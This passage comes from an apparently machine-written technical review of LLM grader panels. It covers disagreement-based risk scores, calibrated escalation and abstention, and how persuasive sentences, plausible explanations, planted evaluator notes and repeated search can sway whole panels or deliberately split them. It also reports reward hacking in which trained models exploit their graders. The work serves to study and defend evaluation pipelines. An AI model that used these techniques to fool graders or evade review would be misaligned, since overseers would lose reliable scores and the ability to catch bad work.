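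SCUR starts with a statistical model that separates four influences on a grader's probability: the panel's shared preference between the answers, how strongly the grader follows that preference, the grader's general leaning towards one option, and test conditions such as the order of the answers. The model predicts each grader's probability on each case from the other graders' responses. SCUR then calculates three signals.

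- Ambiguity is the entropy of the average predicted probability. It is highest when the panel as a whole favours neither answer.
- Mismatch compares each grader's actual probability with the prediction. It is high when a grader confidently prefers an answer that the others' responses don't support, and also when the grader is simply unsure.
- Sensitivity is the estimated change in the probabilities when the researchers swap the order of the answers or reword the grading criteria.

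Each signal becomes a percentile, *z*, which shows how high it is compared with a separate set of cases. The score is

SCUR = 1 − [(1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)(1 − z₃)]^(1/3).

For example, one LLMBar case had percentiles of 0.84, 0.78 and 0.75, which give a score of 0.79. Because of the multiplication, one extreme signal can produce a high score even if the other two are ordinary. None of these steps requires knowing the correct answers. HaluEval and MMLU had no reworded or reordered versions, so their scores use only ambiguity and mismatch.

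Ba and colleagues also tested SCUR on cases where at least 80% of the graders agreed, which is where disagreement is least useful for predicting errors. On all five sets, SCUR had the highest average AUROC of the five signals they compared. However, on a panel of five, these cases include 4–1 votes as well as unanimous ones. A stricter test used only unanimous cases. Vote entropy is the same for all of them, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5, while SCUR averaged 0.69.

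In one Chatbot Arena case, the panel unanimously chose the answer that people had rejected. Ambiguity and mismatch were unremarkable, but sensitivity was near the top of the scale, so SCUR flagged the case. Getting this information took 30 verdicts per case on LLMBar and LLMEval², because the five graders each judged every case under six conditions. SCUR would still miss an error that every grader makes confidently under all six conditions.

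*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) discusses a proof that the graders' scores alone can't reveal an error they all share. It looks for such errors in the models' internal activity instead. It also uses contradictions, because a model that accepts both a claim and its negation must be wrong about one of them.

### Why recall was 90% here and 26% under persuasion

In Kohli's test, graders split on 90% of the errors, whereas in Dutta and Moharir's persuasion test they split on an estimated 26% of the vulnerable cases. Much of this gap comes from how the two tests were set up, rather than from any difference in how well splits predict errors and vulnerability.

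Panel size is the largest difference, since nine graders have many more chances to disagree than two. By our calculation from the votes in Kohli's table, two graders drawn at random from the nine would have disagreed on about 29% of the cases, compared with 68% for the full panel. Those cases would have included only 42% of the full panel's errors.

The results also depend on the mix of cases. Kohli drew a third of the sample from the cases on which people disagreed most. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), which checks software designs against lists of criteria, all nine AI verdicts agreed on 86% of nearly 40,000 decisions, compared with 32% in Kohli's sample. Flagging split verdicts in *SLR-Eval* would therefore select only 14% of decisions, which could not include 90% of the errors unless errors were heavily concentrated among them.

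The tests also defined failure differently. Kohli counted wrong majority verdicts, which occurred in 28% of cases. Dutta and Moharir counted any reversal by an individual grader, even one that corrected a mistake, and almost half of the verdicts failed by that standard. Only 17 of their 100 pairs were split, so even if all 17 were vulnerable, they would make up no more than 35% of the vulnerable pairs.

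Flagging the same share of cases in both tests gives a fairer comparison. The most divided 17% of Kohli's cases contained 32% of the errors, not far above the 26% of flips in the same share of Dutta and Moharir's cases. Whether a vote was split or unanimous predicted both outcomes only modestly, with an AUROC of 0.65 for Kohli's errors and about 0.59 for Dutta and Moharir's flips.

### How far the evidence on errors carries over

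Whether wrong verdicts are easier to change than right ones depends on the attack. When Dutta and Moharir argued against each verdict, wrong ones flipped slightly more often. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, the odds of a flip were 1.54 times as high for right verdicts as for wrong ones, largely because most of the misleading cues favoured the worse answer and so could overturn only a right verdict. If an attacker is promoting bad work, a signal that finds wrong verdicts will partly flag cases where the verdict already favours that work.

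Wang and colleagues ran one of the few tests of whether a model's wrong answers are easier to change than its right ones. They took the questions on which all eight of the model's answers agreed, retrieved documents that might support a different answer, and asked again with those documents. Across three sets of questions, the majority answer changed 14% to 26.5% of the time when it had been wrong, but only 3.3% to 5.5% of the time when it had been right. Telling the model to play devil's advocate, without any documents, changed none of the 746 unanimous answers in the main set.

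Unanimous errors were less stable than unanimous right answers, which supports a link between being wrong and being easy to change. But most of the wrong answers didn't change, and there were far more right answers. In a version with neutral instructions, about 12 of the 100 wrong answers changed (12%), compared with about 23 of the 646 right ones (3.6%). The documents were real medical texts, so the test doesn't show how the model would respond to a fake citation.

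The results on errors are most likely to carry over to weak attempts to sway graders on ordinary work, where a nearly even vote is a sign that little is needed to change the verdict. They are a poor guide to work designed to deceive graders. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that every member of a panel may respond to the same irrelevant feature, which raises the average score without causing disagreement. It therefore recommends measuring how graders' errors are correlated on the answers that an attempt to deceive them could produce. Kohli's 9% error rate for unanimous verdicts comes from sentence pairs that were not written to fool a grader, so it is not an upper limit on the share of unanimous verdicts an attacker could change.

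## Manipulation that moves the whole panel

A manipulative text splits a panel if it sways only some of the graders, but leaves the panel unanimous if it sways all of them. The outcome depends on how strong the manipulation is and on whether texts that sway one grader tend to sway the others.

### How often a successful attack leaves a split

Suppose five graders would all reject an answer on its merits, and a persuasive text wins over each of them with probability 0.6. If they respond independently, the text wins a majority with probability

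10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.68.

The three terms are the chances of a 3–2, a 4–1 and a 5–0 vote for the answer. Only a 5–0 vote has no split, so 89% of successful attacks split the panel. If the graders instead respond identically, the text wins all five votes 60% of the time and none the rest of the time, so the panel never splits.

Real panels probably lie between these extremes. The next table adds a panel whose graders respond identically to half of all texts and independently to the other half. It also adds a stronger text, which wins over each grader 90% of the time.

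| Chance of winning over each grader | How the graders respond | Attacks that win the majority | Successful attacks that leave a split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | independently | 68% | 89% |
| 60% | identically to half of the texts | 64% | 47% |
| 60% | identically | 60% | 0% |
| 90% | independently | 99% | 40% |
| 90% | identically to half of the texts | 95% | 21% |
| 90% | identically | 90% | 0% |

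The stronger text leaves fewer splits even when the graders respond independently. The margin model predicts this when the text's effect on the graders is large compared with the differences among them.

A split also gives almost no indication of whether the attack succeeded or the majority is right, though it is still a reason to check the answer. With independent graders and the weaker text, failed attacks nearly always split the panel too, because the text usually wins at least one vote. The text wins the majority in 66% of split cases, about the same as its overall success rate of 68%.

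### Persuasive phrases in wrong solutions

*Can You Trick the Grader?* tested how much a single persuasive sentence changes a score. GPT-4o wrote deliberately wrong solutions to problems from six collections, ranging from elementary arithmetic to college-level mathematics. Fourteen graders, all from OpenAI or from the Llama and Qwen families, then scored each solution from 0 to 5, with and without the added sentence. The sentences used seven techniques:

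- consistency, a claim that the grader had approved similar work before
- majority, a claim that most people agree with the solution
- authority, a claim that an expert had checked it
- flattery of the grader
- reciprocity, a request to reward the writer's effort
- pity for a writer working under difficult conditions
- identity, a suggestion that approval fits the grader's role.

All 14 graders raised their scores for some combinations of technique and problem set. Among the four graders in the main results, the largest average rise was 8%, when the consistency technique raised the mean score GPT-3.5 gave on competition problems from 3.88 to 4.19. Combining two techniques had a larger effect. The best single technique raised the mean score Qwen 2.5 14B gave by at most 3.4%, and the best pair by up to 10.6%.

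Larger models were not reliably safer, since the techniques succeeded more often on Llama 3.1 70B than on the 8B version. Warning Qwen 2.5 14B to ignore persuasion weakened some techniques but not others, and asking it to reason step by step tended to make the effect worse.

The study reports its results by problem set, not by problem difficulty or grader agreement, so it can't show whether the sentences worked best on solutions that already divided the graders. Mean scores also don't show how many solutions crossed a pass mark.

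One of its smaller tests hints that a small push decides close cases. Qwen 2.5 14B compared two solutions to each of 100 problems, preferring solution A 36% of the time and solution B 41%, and calling the rest ties. When the researchers added a consistency phrase to A, its share rose to 42% and ties fell from 23% to 17.5%, while B's share barely changed. Most of A's gain therefore came from ties, as it did with the other techniques that helped A. However, these are net changes, and one grader's tie is not the same as a split panel.

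Every grader was vulnerable, but the same manipulation could move their scores in opposite directions. A claim that 93% of people agreed with the solution raised Qwen2 7B's mean score on all six problem sets, but lowered the mean scores of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on all six. The claim could therefore split a panel of these three that had agreed. The consistency technique had a more uniform effect, raising the mean score in 22 of the 24 combinations of main grader and problem set.

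### Explanations that sound plausible

A text can also sway most of a panel's graders without flattery or false claims of authority. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested 14 models that read images, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, as graders. The graders saw an image, a question about it and an answer, and judged whether the answer was right. In some runs the answer came with an explanation written by GPT-5.4 mini.

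Without an explanation, the graders rejected 42% of the wrong answers on average. They rejected only 30% when the answers came with either a plain explanation or an argument written to persuade. Twelve of the 14 graders became more willing to accept answers. The graders also accepted more right answers, so their overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, and a developer who tracked only accuracy could easily miss the change. In the margin model, an explanation is a push in favour of whatever answer it accompanies.

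Cai and colleagues did not combine the graders into panels, but their averages suggest how a panel would respond. If three graders with these rates responded independently, the chance that all three accept a wrong answer would rise from 19% to 35% when the answer came with a plain explanation, and the chance of a split would fall from 73% to 63%. A panel whose graders tend to make the same mistakes would be unanimous more often.

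The explanations also changed verdicts that had seemed clear. A grader accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers it had called "definitely incorrect" when they came with a plausible explanation. It accepted only 10% when they came with generic text that gave no real support, so most of the difference was not random variation. On a set of easy questions, which the graders answered correctly 93% of the time, persuasive arguments lowered the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%. How close a verdict is therefore helps predict whether a text can change it, but texts can also change verdicts on easy questions.

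Agarwal and Khanna (2025) found something similar in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, where five small open models chose between a neutral explanation of the truth and a forceful defence of a falsehood. Most made more confident mistakes on ordinary questions than on questions designed to trick a model.

Some exceptions could keep some dissent on a panel. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected slightly more wrong answers when they came with explanations, although Luna became more accepting on a separate set of questions. The graders also differed widely in which of 41 persuasion techniques worked best on them, so an attacker who chose a technique by testing it on one grader might not pick the best one for the rest of the panel.

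### Beliefs that graders share

Graders may also share a bias before anyone tries to exploit it. Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, asked 15 models to rate how persuasive an argument was, from 1 to 7, regardless of whether they agreed with it. One model gave a 1 to the claim, given without evidence, that drinking bleach can cure COVID-19. It gave a 6 to the claim that bleach cannot cure it, and praised that claim's use of evidence, although it also had none. Human raters gave both claims a 1.

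All 15 models favoured claims that matched what they had learned in training, by up to 3.4 points on average. None of the four versions of the instructions removed the bias. Zahraei and colleagues examined the models' reasoning in cases where a claim without evidence received a high score. In 88% of these cases, the model's reasoning mentioned the lack of evidence, but the model gave the high score anyway.

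Graders should often prefer true claims, so this preference is a bias only when the task is to judge something else, such as writing quality. To separate belief from truth, Zahraei and colleagues trained a model on 1,002 documents praising an invented person, Dr Soriel Anvik. The model's rating of the sentence "Soriel Anvik is smart" then rose from 1 to 6, and its rating of one strong argument against Anvik fell from 7 to 1. These are extreme examples, and the average changes were a little over one point. Training on critical documents had the opposite effect.

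If the members of a panel learned the same belief, a weak argument for a conclusion they all favour could win a unanimous vote. But graders biased in the same direction can still disagree, because the size of the bias varied. For well-written essays, an unwelcome conclusion lowered the score by 3.4 points with Gemma 2 9B and by only 0.24 with Llama 3.1 8B. A panel containing both might split on such an essay, and the dissenting grader could be the less biased one.

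In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), graders predicted the results of A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product, and agreed with each other far more than with the actual results. The paper therefore advises developers to check for this problem by comparing the two kinds of agreement before they treat a consensus as evidence.

### A manipulator who learns from the panel

So far the attacker has written only one text, but an attacker who can see the results can try many versions and keep the one that does best. In the five-grader example with independent responses, a single text wins all five votes 8% of the time. With ten unrelated texts, the chance that at least one wins all five votes is 55%.

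*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* analyses this kind of search for panels that average their scores. Suppose someone produces *K* candidate answers and the panel selects the one with the highest average. If each grader's errors have a standard deviation of σ, and are no more prone to extremes than a bell curve, then the expected amount by which the panel overrates the selected answer is at most

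σ × √(2 ln K / effective votes),

leaving aside any error that affects all the candidates equally. More attempts raise this limit and more effective votes lower it. Nine graders with the 2.18 effective votes that Kohli measured have the same limit against about 150 attempts as one grader has against ten. This is an upper bound, so the real overrating may be smaller. It also assumes that the search doesn't make the graders' errors larger or more similar, which a clever attacker might achieve.

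Averaging the graders' scores cancels the errors that make them disagree and leaves the ones they share. A search for high average scores can therefore find answers that the whole panel overrates, even if the attacker never tries to avoid splitting the panel.

The same paper tested real graders on school maths problems. A very small model wrote 32 answers to each problem, about 3% of them correct, and a panel of five graders selected the one with the highest average score. The selected answer was right for 10% of the 120 test problems, although at least one of the 32 was right for about 37%. The panel did 2.8 percentage points better than single graders and overrated its choices less. None of the five alternatives to a plain average, such as taking the lowest score, selected significantly better answers.

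Training against a panel is a much longer search for ways to manipulate it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learned to solve school maths problems by earning higher scores from four small models, one of which was itself. Accuracy rose at first and then fell, while the panel's score kept rising. The model had found patterns of reasoning that most of the graders endorsed even though the solutions were wrong. The study doesn't report how often any grader dissented. Adding the correct answer to 1% of the grading prompts largely prevented the decline.

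This can also distort research on attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) points out that when a new chatbot attack gets a high success rate from AI graders, it may only be better at exploiting the graders.

If a developer sends split cases to a person, attackers have a reason to try to control whether the panel splits. Someone promoting bad work would want a unanimous vote, while someone trying to delay a rival's work or overwhelm the reviewers would want splits. Creating a split is much easier than changing a verdict, because the attacker has to sway only one grader. If a text sways each of five independent graders with probability 0.2, it changes the majority verdict 6% of the time but splits the panel 67% of the time. These figures are only calculations, since none of the experiments in this section tested an attacker with either goal.

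### Earlier lessons from reward models

Researchers met the same problem earlier with reward models, graders whose scores developers use to train another model. The trained model may learn to raise its scores without doing better work, a problem called reward hacking. In 2023, Thomas Coste and colleagues trained several reward models and combined their scores cautiously, for instance by using the lowest score or by lowering the score when the models disagreed. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that this reduced reward hacking.

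Lowering an answer's score when graders disagree treats a split as a warning sign, so it discourages answers that divide the graders but does nothing about answers they all overrate. In the same year, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that every member of an ensemble shared some failures, which training could still exploit. Ensembles worked better when their members already differed before they were trained as reward models. Earlier, in 2022, Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving had used disagreement to choose which examples people should label, and it did no better than choosing at random.

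*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) later gave a mathematical account of both results. If the reward models' errors average out to zero, the gap between the result of training and the best possible result shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of models, *n*, grows. If the reward models come from the same base model and share its mistakes, adding more of them doesn't remove those mistakes.

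Some later work reduced the computation that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs in which several reward models share most of their parts, and others that average the models' parameters into one. Averaging saves computation but leaves a single model, so there is no disagreement to monitor. Other work aimed to repair the graders. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) trained a model to find answers that fool a reward model, then added those answers to the reward model's training. This made the reward models harder to exploit, whereas earlier ensembles had slowed reward hacking without preventing it.

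### When a varied panel helps

A panel can still resist manipulation better than a single grader, because a majority vote magnifies whichever response is more likely. If a text has a 40% chance of persuading each of five independent graders, it has only a 32% chance of persuading a majority. When the chance for each grader is above 50%, voting helps the attacker. A panel is therefore most useful when most of its members already resist the attack.

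*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) measured how often a note planted for the evaluator reversed the verdicts of seven decision models, which are graders that write no reasoning. The note reversed less than 5% of verdicts in five of the models, 23% in Jev 1.14 and 49% in Mercury-Decide. In a panel of three resistant models and the two vulnerable ones, the note could overturn a unanimous verdict only if it reversed the vote of at least one resistant model. If it reversed only the vulnerable models' votes, the majority would hold and the split would expose the attack.

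*Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2025) found that panels mixing different kinds of model resisted attacks better than panels of one kind, and that mixed panels of seven did better than those of five. For manipulation that is part of the content, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends checking whether a panel's verdicts agree, because filters for suspicious commands can't detect it.

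But a developer can't choose a varied panel by company name or model size alone. *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing* (2026) measured agreement within panels of three graders using Fleiss' kappa, which is like Cohen's kappa but works for more than two graders. Kappa ranged from 0.55 to 0.88 depending only on which graders were on the panel. Pairs of related models agreed only slightly more than other pairs, and a model's size did not predict how robust it was. A more reliable test is to give candidate graders the same manipulative texts and see whether they fail on the same ones.

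How a panel combines its scores can also help. Acharya and colleagues propose a robust average called the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the graders' scores. It is useful when graders score several qualities at once. Suppose most graders give an answer about 2.5 out of 5 for both accuracy and clarity, and a corrupted grader gives it 0 for accuracy and 5 for clarity. Each score is possible, but the pair is far from all the others, so it has little influence on the result.

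Acharya and colleagues tested this on 13 models by corrupting up to half of the scores. When they replaced 30% of the scores with random extremes, a panel of three models with 38 billion parameters in total was more accurate than Mistral Large 3, a single model with 675 billion. When the graders' errors were only ordinary noise, the plain average worked better.

In these tests the researchers corrupted the scores directly, so the results don't show how many graders a single persuasive text would move. A robust average fails once most of the scores are corrupted, so if a text gets three of five graders to accept an answer, the average treats the two rejections as outliers and gives them less weight. A developer who uses a robust average should therefore also keep the individual scores, since the disagreement may be the only sign of the attack.

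## Using a split to route cases or abstain

A developer who keeps the individual votes can use them to decide which verdicts to accept. The simplest pipeline has four steps:

1. Every grader on the panel assesses the case separately.
2. If they all agree, the pipeline accepts their verdict.
3. If they split, it sends the case to a stronger model, which judges it without seeing the votes.
4. If the stronger model is also unsure, the case goes to a person or receives no verdict.

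Escalation means passing a case on, and abstention means leaving it without an automatic verdict. The effect of abstaining depends on the task. A developer can drop the abstained cases from a benchmark, but the remaining cases will be easier than the full set. A moderation system that abstains on a reported post must still either leave it up or take it down until someone reviews it.

### When a review is worth its cost

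The basic rule is to escalate a case when the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of a review. If *p* is the chance that the verdict is wrong, *C* the cost of a wrong verdict and *R* the cost of a review, the pipeline should escalate when

p × C > R, or equivalently p > R / C.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) credits this way of setting a threshold to C. K. Chow (1970) and Charles Elkan (2001).

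Suppose a wrong verdict costs $20 and a review costs $2, so a review is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 10%. In Kohli's test of nine graders, unanimous verdicts were wrong 9% of the time and 8–1 verdicts 21% of the time, so the developer should accept the unanimous verdicts and review every split. If a review cost $10, the threshold would be 50%. Among votes divided between two labels, only the 5–4 ones, which were wrong 53% of the time, would then be worth reviewing.

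The rule assumes the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer is wrong with probability *q*, a review lowers the risk of error by only *p* − *q*. A reviewer who errs on 10% of the 8–1 cases reduces the expected cost of each by $2.20, just above the $2 fee.

For manipulation, *p* is the chance that someone attacks the case multiplied by the chance that the attack succeeds. In Dutta and Moharir's experiment, challenges flipped 75% of verdicts on split cases and 43% on agreed ones. If attackers target one case in ten and each flip costs $20, the expected loss is $1.50 for a split case and $0.86 for an agreed one. The split affects the decision only when the price of a review lies between these two amounts, in which case the developer should review only the split cases. If a review costs less than $0.86, the developer should review every case, and if it costs more than $1.50, none.

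### Error at a given coverage

Coverage is the share of cases on which the pipeline accepts an automatic verdict. Raising coverage usually raises the error rate among accepted verdicts, because the pipeline has to accept less certain ones. In Kohli's data, accepting only 9–0 votes gives 32% coverage and a 9% error rate. Adding the 8–1 votes gives 50% coverage and 13% error, and accepting everything gives 28% error.

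Two warning signals are easiest to compare when each is used to accept the same share of cases. When Ba and colleagues accepted the half of the MMLU exam questions with the lowest vote entropy, 9.8% of the accepted verdicts were wrong. Choosing the half with SCUR, their combined risk score, lowered the error rate to 6.2%. On Chatbot Arena, the error rate was 25% with vote entropy and 20% with SCUR.

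These rates come from cases with known answers. In practice, a developer has to choose a threshold using a small labelled sample, called a calibration set, and then apply it to unlabelled cases.

### How a guarantee sets the threshold

The obvious method, taking the loosest threshold that meets the error target on the calibration set, can miss the target on new cases because it favours thresholds that passed by luck. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) tested this method in *Trust or Escalate*, with GPT-4-turbo comparing summaries and a target of 90% agreement with people. The chosen threshold met the target on new cases in only 47.5% of 1,000 random divisions of the data.

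Their own method replaces the observed error rate with a cautious upper limit, which is the highest true error rate still reasonably compatible with the number of mistakes in the sample. It calculates this limit for the strictest threshold first, then loosens the threshold step by step until the limit exceeds the target.

Suppose the developer wants 90% confidence that the error rate is at most 10%. If 5 of 100 accepted calibration cases are wrong, the upper limit on the error rate is about 9.1%, so the threshold passes. If 6 are wrong, the limit is just over 10% and the threshold fails. Even with no mistakes, the threshold needs at least 22 accepted cases to pass.

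Jung and colleagues used about 500 labelled cases and a cascade of three graders. Mistral 7B judged each case first. If its confidence was too low, the case went to GPT-3.5, and then to GPT-4-turbo if GPT-3.5's confidence was also too low. The pipeline abstained if no grader's confidence was high enough. On the summaries, the cascade gave a verdict on 56% of cases and met the 90% target in 91% of runs.

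Their measure of confidence resembles a panel made from a single model. They gave the model five sets of examples in turn, showing how different annotators had judged earlier cases, and averaged its five predictions. On AlpacaEval, this raised GPT-4-turbo's AUROC for predicting agreement with people from 0.64 to 0.72. Examples with random labels gave 0.71, so most of the improvement did not depend on imitating real annotators.

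The five predictions per model also made the cascade expensive. On Chatbot Arena, it cost 2.8 times as much as running GPT-4 once on every case. Using one prediction per model reduced that to 0.66 times as much, and coverage fell from 63% to 61%.

Human annotators also disagreed more on the cases where this pipeline abstained. On average, 82% of them chose the majority answer in abstained cases, compared with 90% in accepted ones. This supports using uncertainty to find close cases, but it also means that a single person's opinion would settle these cases less reliably.

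### A looser guarantee and a second look

In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) accept more cases by offering a weaker guarantee. They show the grader each pair of answers in both orders, average its probabilities, and use the entropy of the average to measure uncertainty. They then choose the loosest threshold that satisfies a scoring rule on the calibration set. With a 10% error target, each correct accepted verdict adds 0.1 points, each wrong one subtracts 0.9, and the total must be at least 1.

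With 100 accepted cases, 9 mistakes satisfy this budget, since 91 × 0.1 − 9 × 0.9 = 1. The method in *Trust or Escalate* allowed only 5. SCOPE allows more because it keeps the error rate at or below 10% on average over many possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can lead to a higher rate. *Trust or Escalate* limits how often the rate can exceed 10%.

The SCOPE paper also shows how restrictive it is to use only vote counts. Badshah and colleagues tested a version of *Trust or Escalate* on MT-Bench that counted the votes of five simulated annotators instead of averaging their probabilities. Votes of 3–2, 4–1 and 5–0 give only three levels of confidence, and in effect only unanimous cases could pass. Coverage was 17% to 23%, compared with 25% to 54% for SCOPE.

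Both methods abstain when the grader lacks a fact it could have looked up. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), by the same researchers, adds a web search before abstaining. The grader first checks an answer without searching. If its confidence is too low, the system searches the web for the question and has the grader check the answer again using the top three results, with a separate confidence threshold. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 grader and a 20% error target, searching raised coverage on Natural Questions from 7% to 82%.

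The search results made the grader less certain in 14% to 29% of cases, which the second threshold is meant to catch. The proof of the guarantee covers only a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the calibration tries many pairs and keeps the one that accepts the most cases. The researchers offer a stricter version that corrects for trying many pairs. In the main tests, the observed error rate still stayed at or below the target, although the "correct" labels came from another language model that compared answers with a reference.

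The next table gives some results from all three methods. JudgeBench is a set of difficult comparisons in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. TriviaQA and HotpotQA are sets of factual questions.

| Method and grader | Cases | Error target | Coverage | Observed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jung and colleagues, cascade of three | Chatbot Arena | 15% | 63% | 14% |
| Badshah and colleagues, SCOPE with Llama 3.1 70B | RewardBench | 10% | 94% | 9.9% |
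| SCOPE with Llama 3.1 70B | Chatbot Arena | 10% | 58% | 9.9% |
| SCOPE with Qwen 2.5 14B | JudgeBench | 10% | 11% | 5.9% |
| Badshah and colleagues, web search with Qwen3 8B | TriviaQA | 10% | 63% | 8% |
| Web search with Qwen3 8B | HotpotQA | 10% | 4% | 5% |
| Web search with Qwen3 8B | HotpotQA | 20% | 74% | 18% |

A guarantee limits the error rate but not the number of abstentions. If the grader is weak or the cases are hard, the pipeline meets its error target by abstaining on almost every case.

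### A cheap grader in front of a strong one

Li and colleagues tested a two-step cascade with recent models. The decision model Jev graded each case first. The pipeline accepted Jev's verdict if Jev gave it a probability of at least 0.9, averaged over both orders of the answers. Otherwise, GPT-6 Astra judged the case.

The researchers fixed this threshold before looking at the 1,610 test pairs from RewardBench and JudgeBench. The cascade escalated 31% of them and was right 93.4% of the time, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the fee. It could beat GPT-6 because Jev's answers were confident and correct on some pairs that GPT-6 got wrong. The whole gain came from RewardBench. On the harder JudgeBench pairs, the cascade escalated 65% and was slightly less accurate than GPT-6, though the difference could be due to chance.

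A live test on two new sets of difficult pairs gave a similar result. Jev alone was right on 76% of the 570 test pairs. The cascade escalated 74% of the pairs, matched GPT-6's accuracy of 90.2%, and saved about a quarter of the fee.

For the live test, Li and colleagues set each threshold using 100 labelled pairs from the same kind of work, with an allowance for sampling error similar to the one in *Trust or Escalate*. They had tested this allowance on many small calibration sets drawn from their earlier data. Thresholds based only on observed accuracy lost more than two percentage points compared with GPT-6 in 40% to 50% of draws. With the allowance and about 100 labels, this happened in about 5% of draws.

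The second grader can correct only the errors it doesn't also make. Across all 350 JudgeBench pairs, GPT-6 corrected 60 of Jev's 75 errors and repeated the other 15.

Escalation also can't correct a mistake if an attacker makes the first grader confident in the wrong answer, because the case then never reaches the stronger grader. *JEV-as-a-Judge* has some evidence on this from RM-Bench, which presents right and wrong answers in several styles. Among the verdicts that Jev gave with at least 0.9 confidence, 1.5% were wrong when the right answer was more elaborate, and 7.9% were wrong when the wrong answer was more elaborate. GPT-6 was much harder to mislead, with 90.1% accuracy on pairs where the wrong answer was more elaborate and 91.8% on pairs in matching styles, but the pipeline would not have sent it Jev's confident mistakes. To match GPT-6 on the misleading pairs, the pipeline would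 have needed a confidence threshold of 0.99 and would have escalated 76% of cases.

A panel of cheap graders has the same weakness. If every grader votes for a text, the pipeline accepts it without running the stronger model.

### Why the guarantee fails against a manipulator

The guarantees in *Trust or Escalate*, SCOPE and *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* all assume that future cases resemble the calibration cases so closely that, if someone shuffled the two sets together, nothing about the cases would reveal which were which.

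Ordinary changes in the cases being graded can break this assumption. Badshah and colleagues set a threshold for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on RewardBench, with a 10% error target, and applied it to the harder Chatbot Arena. The pipeline accepted 98% of cases and was wrong on 20% of them. A threshold set on MT-Bench and applied to the easier RewardBench kept the error rate at 3.5%, but it accepted only 67% of cases when it could have accepted 98%.

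Milder changes did less damage. Jung and colleagues calibrated the cascade on answers from one group of chatbots and tested it on answers from another, and it still met its targets in more than 90% of runs. Badshah and colleagues repeated the searches for the web-search method three months later. Many of the top results had changed, but the error rate stayed below the target.

Nobody in either test chose the new cases to defeat the threshold, as a manipulator would. Suppose a pipeline accepts 600 of 1,000 ordinary cases and 60 of those verdicts are wrong, which just meets a 10% target. An attacker then submits 100 bad answers that win a confident, unanimous vote. The pipeline now accepts 700 cases, of which 160 (23%) are wrong. The only visible change is a rise in coverage from 60% to 64%. *SCOPE* lists "strategic model behaviors" among the things that could weaken its guarantee.

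Adding manipulated texts to the calibration set would help against attacks of the same kind and frequency, but not against an attacker who sees which texts get through and uses that to write new ones.

The guarantee limits how often verdicts are wrong, but a right verdict may still be easy to overturn on appeal. A developer could run the same calibration on flips instead of errors by challenging the panel on each labelled case and counting the verdicts that change. But Dutta and Moharir found that even agreed verdicts flipped 43% of the time. At that rate, no threshold based on the split could meet a 10% target, and the pipeline would have to abstain on every case.

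### Doubt that an expert label can resolve

Sending the most divided cases to experts is wasteful if the experts are also divided. Lail therefore tries to estimate how much of a case's uncertainty additional labels would remove. It treats the grader's prediction as worth a certain number of human labels and combines it with the labels already collected.

Suppose a prediction is worth five labels, which is about what Lail found on one dataset, and the grader predicts an even split among experts on two cases. The first case has ten labels, five on each side, and the second has none. Both estimates are 50–50, so their entropy is the same. But one more label would move the first estimate by about 3 percentage points and the second by about 8, so a developer who wants to reduce error should buy the label for the second case.

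Lail tested this on ChaosNLI, a set of 3,113 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people. When a tenth of the pairs could be escalated, choosing them by the grader's estimated ignorance removed 83% more error than choosing them by total entropy. But choosing the pairs with the fewest labels did about as well. The grader seemed to be about equally familiar with all the pairs, so the method had little besides the number of labels to distinguish them. The method also has no defence against a grader that deliberately distorts the signals used to estimate its reliability.

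Guarding against manipulation may call for different priorities. One more opinion adds little to a case that evenly divides experts, but a persuasive message may be able to decide it. A developer could set a fixed default for such cases, or settle the disputed policy question for all of them at once, so that the outcome no longer depends on who argues best.

### Spending 170 reviews on 1,000 cases

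Most developers can't review every doubtful case, so they have to choose which ones to review. Suppose a panel grades 1,000 cases and splits on 170, and the flip rates are again 75% for split cases and 43% for agreed ones. An attacker could then flip about 484 verdicts, about 357 of them on cases where the panel agreed. Suppose also that the developer can review 170 cases and that a review always protects the verdict.

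| Split cases reviewed | Agreed cases reviewed | Vulnerable verdicts caught | Margin of error for the flip rate on agreed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 | 0 | 128 | no estimate |
| 150 | 20 | 121 | ±22 points |
| 100 | 70 | 105 | ±12 points |
| about 29 (random sample of all cases) | about 141 | 82 | ±8 points |

Reviewing every split case catches the largest number of vulnerable verdicts, about 56% more than reviewing a random sample. But the developer couldn't tell how many it misses, because they wouldn't review any cases where the graders agreed.

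Moving 70 reviews from split cases to agreed ones loses about 22 catches, or about a third of a catch per review on average. In return, the developer learns that between 31% and 55% of the agreed verdicts, or about 260 to 450 cases, are vulnerable. This is enough to show that most of the vulnerable cases are ones where the panel agreed.

The developer has to sample the agreed cases at random, or the estimate will not apply to the rest of them. The developer also has to challenge the panel on the sampled cases, because checking the verdicts alone measures how often they are wrong but not how easily they change.

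Even if none of the 70 agreed cases in the sample were vulnerable, the true rate could be as high as 4%, or about 35 of the 830.

### Other ways to trigger a review

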